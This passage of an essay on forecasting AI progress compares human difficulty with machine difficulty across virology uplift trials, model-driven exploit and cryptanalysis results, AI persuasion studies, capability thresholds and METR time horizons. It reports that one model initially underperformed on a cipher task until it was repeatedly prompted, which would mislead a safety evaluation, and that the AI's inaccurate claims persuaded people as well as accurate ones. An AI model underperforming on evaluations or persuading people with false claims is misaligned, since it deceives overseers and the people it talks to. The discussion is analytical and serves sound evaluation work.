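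The other possible cause is that respondents, like SecureBio, expected the virologists to score higher than they did. A forecaster who expected them to score 60 percent would have given too late a date even with a perfect prediction of the models' scores.

### Virology in the laboratory

Uplift is researchers' term for the difference that AI makes to what a person can achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of uplift in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that modeled part of the work of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Three tasks formed the core of the work,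 and 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

So few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have failed to detect it about two times in three. There are signs of some benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of that group managed to grow human cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. An analysis that the researchers added after seeing the results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

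Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives median forecasts of the share of people who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
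| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was large enough to refute the overall forecast for the AI group. If the true success rate had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million.

These forecasters overestimated AI, whereas those asked about the virology test had underestimated it. Judging by human difficulty doesn't explain this error, because anyone who assumed that laboratory work was too hard for AI to help with would have given a low figure and been nearly right. Models had beaten virologists on the written test by the time of this survey, and forecasters may have concluded that the models could also teach practical laboratory skills, as a human expert might.

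The virologists also wrongly expected 30 percent of novices to succeed without AI. They may have underestimated the difficulty because such work is routine for them, but there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between their forecasts and the other forecasters' could be due to chance.

### Why written and practical skill come apart

An expert who writes a test question has already noticed what matters and described it in the right terms, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench has to do both when asking a model for help, then judge whether the reply makes sense. In one task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

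Some knowledge is also easier to show than to write down. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The same lack of written descriptions has slowed the development of household robots. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so the problem wasn't just that some participants ignored them.

*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that protocols written by AI have worked in real laboratories. A model's instructions can therefore be correct, but a novice may still be unable to follow them.

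Not all practical work is hard for novices, either. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI succeeded.

In the 2025 study, the median expert gave a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virology team. AI did match it, but the median in the later survey was still 0.3 percent for 2028, and it fell to 0.2 percent after forecasters saw the trial results. Different people answered slightly different questions in the two surveys, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict. Still, the later forecasters don't seem to have concluded from the test score that the risk was five times higher.

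AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* makes a much stronger claim, that publicly available models raise the risk "by orders of magnitude". That is hard to reconcile with a trial in which the likely benefit on a typical task was less than threefold, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) divides that ability into finding a flaw in a program and then developing an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't.

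Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A forecaster who had extended the trend in machine scores would therefore have been wrong about Mythos, but not because of any judgment about human difficulty. The forecast would also have been off by months, while the median forecast on the virology test was off by at least five years.

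The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks that the model may be about as good at finding flaws as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at it. If so, earlier models already had an ability that is rare among people, although it became famous only with Mythos Preview.

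A real cyberattack requires many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

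### Codes that experts had failed to break

Cryptographers openly rely on human difficulty, trusting a code partly because many experts have tried and failed to break it. AI has now weakened some of that evidence.

HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems.

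Mythos Preview also made the best attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. At first the model barely tried, replying that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its type. It had probably learned that reputation from human writing. It found the new attack only after a researcher told it several times to look for original ideas. A safety test that accepted the first reply would have recorded the model as incapable of this. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

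On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods and see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies now aim to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. The US government has also called for a faster switch. This response fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's, since governments and companies acted on technical evidence before the public had seen any harm. But cryptographers already had replacement standards and a custom of reporting flaws, which many other fields lack.

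### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about British policy. Relative to a chat about something else, AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and random members of the public by 4.7. Because people think of persuasion as a talent, a forecaster might not have predicted this result until AI had acquired the best persuaders' charm or feel for an audience.

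The debaters then practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, though the gain could be due to chance. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

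The AI could therefore win by supplying more information in the time available, without having more skill per word than a champion debater. Supplying information that quickly is very hard for people and easy for a language model. This would mislead a forecaster waiting for machines to develop a champion's talent.

However, beating experts in a conversation doesn't amount to mass persuasion. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, which a political campaign would find hard to arrange for millions of voters. In another experiment, AI raised the average donation out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four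 and a half months later.

### Thresholds stated in human terms

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and they often define these thresholds by what people can do. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "high" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the "critical" threshold if it enables experts to create dangerous new threats. The UK AI Security Institute sorts its hacking challenges into levels for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts.

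Thresholds of this kind are important because the danger depends partly on how many people can do harm. AI Frontiers attributes the low risk so far partly to the small number of virologists from top programs, which it puts at a few hundred. A threshold based on how much a model helps novices addresses this directly, and a trial can test it under realistic conditions. Benchmark scores are harder to interpret, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says how they translate into real-world risk is still an open question.

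But a completion rate can give little warning when a model has a jagged profile. Suppose that a project has three steps, and that novices with AI help succeed at each of the first two 90 percent of the time and at the third 5 percent of the time. They will complete the project only 4 percent of the time. If a new model raises their success rate on the third step to 90 percent, they will complete the project 73 percent of the time. This hypothetical example shows why it is useful to record progress at each step, as Hong and colleagues did.

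The result also depends on who receives the help. A trained laboratory technician might be good at the practical steps that novices fail at and lack only the knowledge that a model can supply. A threshold based on novices could miss a large benefit to people like this.

Comparing a model's score with experts' scores can also mislead, because the same score can reflect different abilities in a model and a person. AI Frontiers objects that some companies set their thresholds so high that real virologists, who certainly could cause harm, would score too low to count as a concern. But a virologist who gets 22 percent on the test can also run an experiment and notice when it goes wrong, while a model that gets 44 percent can't do the physical work, and its users may not be able to either. The model isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as the virologist, but a threshold that ignores the virologist's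 practical skill is also badly calibrated.

The experts' score also stops being informative once a model passes it. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still gave the experts' 21.1 percent on the test's text-only questions as its human reference, although models had passed the median virologist in 2024. SecureBio has found cases where several models consistently give different answers from the experts, which raises the question of whether the experts' answers are right. "Expert level" doesn't describe a system that finds a weakness every expert missed, or one that a company can run in thousands of copies.

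Developers can avoid some of these problems by stating what a system must do, with what help and at what cost. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly did this for hacking by tying its "high" threshold to automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. This is harder in biology, because safe tests can cover only part of the work and a trial takes months. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old. After seeing those results, forecasters expected that if the trial were repeated, 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

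## What predicts machine difficulty better than human impressions do?

Measurements of human difficulty are more useful to forecasters than impressions of it. The strongest candidate measure is the time a skilled person needs for a task. The research organization METR has used this measure since 2025 to track AI agents, and many forecasts of AI progress now rely on it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

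Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data between two formats, using only examples to work out the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing stock trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

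Professionals with about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. This average suits times that differ by multiples, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

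P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the value of t at which P is one half, and the steepness β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model's curve, with the logarithm of human time as task difficulty. The Rasch model estimates difficulty from the solvers' own results, whereas METR assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines.

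If an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.86, its chance of success on a one-hour task is 1/(1 + (1/2)^0.86) = 1/1.551, or 64 percent.

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

In this example, the horizon at 80 percent success is a fifth of the horizon at 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' horizons were four to six times shorter at 80 percent.

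The leading models' 50 percent horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

### How much human time explains

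In the 2025 study, human time accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the models' average success on a task, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.91. That is much stronger than most correlations for exam questions and word puzzles. But the longest task took people more than 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and forecasters usually compare tasks that are closer in length. Using the formula that adjusts a correlation for a narrower range, the correlation among tasks that take people 30 minutes to eight hours would be only about −0.47, if the tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

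The link between human time and machine difficulty also varies with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that machine difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may come from measuring it in human time.

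Even where the link between human and machine difficulty is strong, it describes averages better than single tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only that a task takes people two hours could not have predicted which group it belonged to.

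### Whose time, and for what work?

The same task can take some people much longer than others. When METR tested agents on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A horizon of 27 hours therefore refers to how long a capable newcomer would take, and a newcomer might need days for what an experienced colleague finishes in an afternoon.

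This may explain why horizons look shorter inside AI companies. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates for research tasks that OpenAI's staff handed to agents:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's drawn through the October figures crosses 50 percent at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who know their own projects, that familiarity alone could explain a gap that large. The rise since March is harder to interpret because staff also changed which tasks they delegated.

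In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart are badly misleading. Naam compares a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. But the 26.7 hours is an estimate based on other benchmarks, while METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50 percent success. By the usual ratio, that means roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80 percent. Naam's criticism is still partly right, because even 4.5 hours is more than twenty times the horizons inside the two companies, and familiarity alone can't easily explain so large a gap.

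The kind of work matters as well as its length. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents within OpenAI succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Work that no program can grade seems especially difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work.

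Long tasks can also consist of many easy steps, like William Shanks's calculation of π. METR tries to exclude these, so it would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But the distinction blurs for large projects. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, observes that several people can split a month of software work fairly well but can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test. When agents' measured horizon was about 12 hours, they had already written a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, which would have taken a person weeks or months.

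Cotra suspects that agents able to do 80-hour tasks reliably could make progress on projects of almost any size by dividing the work among themselves, but doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it, which would leave out the time that splitting the work can save.

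Conversely, some tasks are quick for people but hard for machines. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples, and concludes that human time can't explain all improvements in AI.

### A weaker link across the labor market

Researchers at MIT looked at thousands of tasks from across the labor market and found a weaker link between a task's length and AI's success than METR had. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts two ways AI might improve. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from almost never succeeding at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding within a few years. In a "rising tide", it improves more gradually across many tasks at once. The researchers found mostly a rising tide.

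The two findings are connected through β. For an agent's success on a given task to rise from 10 to 90 percent, its horizon must grow by a factor of

81^(1/β)

With a β of 0.86, this is a factor of about 165, or a little over seven doublings. Those would take about four years at 207 days per doubling, or just over two years at 3.6 months. A weaker link means a smaller β. Halving β would double the number of doublings, so workers would have longer to notice the change, but a forecaster would learn less from a task's length about whether AI could do it.

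METR and MIT may both be right. METR's tasks are mostly of one broad kind, whereas a task in nursing and one in accounting differ in much more than length. Results on exam questions also suggested that human difficulty is a better guide within one kind of task than across kinds. The MIT result doesn't rule out surges in particular areas, such as the recent one on the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects.

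### Extending a measured trend

A forecaster can also extend the growth of the time horizon without interpreting what the horizon means. This avoids some of the problems with human time, because an error that affects every model equally changes the level of the trend but not its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human times in METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could also distort the slope.

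The table compares several expectations about the 50 percent horizon with METR's measurements.

| Expectation | Horizon expected | Horizon measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress in 2025 (Greenblatt) | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| o3's horizon doubling every 207 days | 13 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
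| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |

The first row describes a scenario, not a median forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, because companies were greatly expanding training with automatic rewards. Progress did speed up, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, but there was no large jump. The second row is a simple extrapolation from the 2025 paper. It was too low by about one doubling, or seven months at the old rate, a small error compared with those in the milestone surveys.

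Cotra's two forecasts show the danger of reacting to a single result. In January, Cotra started from a horizon of five hours, extended the long-run trend to somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised that to 24 in case progress had accelerated. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low. But the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was weak evidence that progress had sped up. The January forecast has been more accurate so far. However, METR has since changed its tasks, and Cotra had doubted that METR could measure a horizon as long as 100 hours.

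### The spring 2026 panel

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for AI experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the longest horizon when it opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which already exceeded the public's median forecast.

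The other two medians were probably too low as well. Mythos Preview had a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent success and a horizon about a fifth as long at 80 percent, in line with the ratio from 2025. If the ratio also holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon reported in November corresponds to roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80 percent.

The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months between April and December, almost exactly the average for 2019 to 2025. The 135-day doubling time of 2025 gives 5.6 hours from the same starting point. The panelists may not have extrapolated from the average, but the more recent trend would have given them a more accurate forecast. The median forecast for when models would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If growth continues at the pace METR reported in November,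 models will reach that horizon in the first half of 2027.

### Rating what a task demands

Human time puts all of a task's difficulty into a single number. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead rate each question on 18 scales, covering demands such as reasoning, attention and specialist knowledge. A model's results on rated questions show how its success falls as each demand rises, and this profile predicts how it will do on questions it hasn't seen. The forecasts for two questions that each take a person ten minutes can then differ if one requires obscure knowledge and the other a long deduction.

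Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks. Their ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods trained directly on the question text, especially when the tasks were new. This is good evidence that ratings can predict what an existing model will do, but not yet that they can forecast future models, which would also require a trend for each ability. The scales can also miss obstacles in the machine's setup, such as a harness that deletes the model's reasoning between moves.

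### Data, feedback and computing power

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree and badly for tasks it can't do at all. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could only do work for which a programmer could write out the rules. Deep learning soon removed that limit. Economists then described AI as a technology for making predictions, shortly before it began to write and draw. In both cases, forecasters expected future systems to be better versions of current ones.

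Erdil proposes asking what it would take to build a system for the task, rather than how hard the task seems to people. A forecaster would look at how much training data exists, how easily developers can get feedback on whether an attempt succeeded, and how much computation the brain uses for the same work. These factors and Erdil's evolutionary argument suggest that scientific reasoning should be among the easier things to automate. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that prediction.

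The approach has predicted the order of advances better than their dates. Greenblatt's scenario for 2025 used similar reasoning about feedback and computing power, but models passed eight hours only by February 2026, about half a year later than in the scenario. Erdil's estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2030 shows why dates are hard to predict. He assumes that discovering learning methods as good as the brain's will take between 10³⁰ operations, roughly the most that developers might already have used, and 10⁴⁵, a limit based on evolution and physics. He treats each factor of ten in between as equally likely to be the one that suffices. If the number of operations used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 factors, which gives a 20 percent chance. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true figure is higher.

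Lowering the upper limit to 10⁴⁰ would raise the 20 percent to 30 percent. Nobody has evidence that would settle the limit, so the calculation is a better reason to take the possibility seriously than to predict any particular year.

### Forecasting one milestone

These methods suit different situations, so a forecaster can combine them in a short procedure:

1. State the task, the setup and the standard of success, including speed and cost.
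2. Find out how the best current systems do on that exact task, especially where they fail.
3. If they sometimes succeed, extend the measured trend at both its long-run and its recent rate.
4. If there is no trend, ask what data, feedback and money are available, and give a wide range.
5. Use human difficulty mainly to order versions of the same task.

The laundry milestone from the 2016 survey, folding clothes as fast and as well as the median clothing store employee, is still unmet. To meet it, a robot must fold a variety of clothes, not just white towels, without remote control. The robot's price doesn't matter because the question was about feasibility.

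In early 2026, robots still failed to fold jeans a quarter of the time and took at least ten times as long as a person. Human difficulty is useful for ranking the garments, since robots have done best with towels, then T-shirts, then jeans, as most people would expect. Jeans are therefore a better guide than towels to when robots will be able to fold laundry.

No one has published a consistent series of folding speeds, so the third step gives only a conditional answer. A tenfold increase in speed takes 3.3 doublings:

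| If folding speed doubles every | Robots match people on jeans in |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Late 2027 |
| 12 months | Mid-2029 |
| 24 months | Late 2032 |

The fourth step helps us choose among these rates. Figure's spending on recordings of chores should help, since these have already made its robots much more successful in unfamiliar homes. Commercial laundries are paying for the technology, and a camera can check much of a fold automatically. But simulated cloth is still a poor substitute for real cloth, and the robots must become more reliable as well as faster.

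A median forecast of 2030 seems reasonable, with the middle half of the probability between 2028 and 2033. The median is slightly later than the middle row to allow for reliability. The yearly doubling is a guess, but it is easy to check. If it is right, robots should take at most about two and a half times as long as a person to fold a pair of jeans by early 2028.
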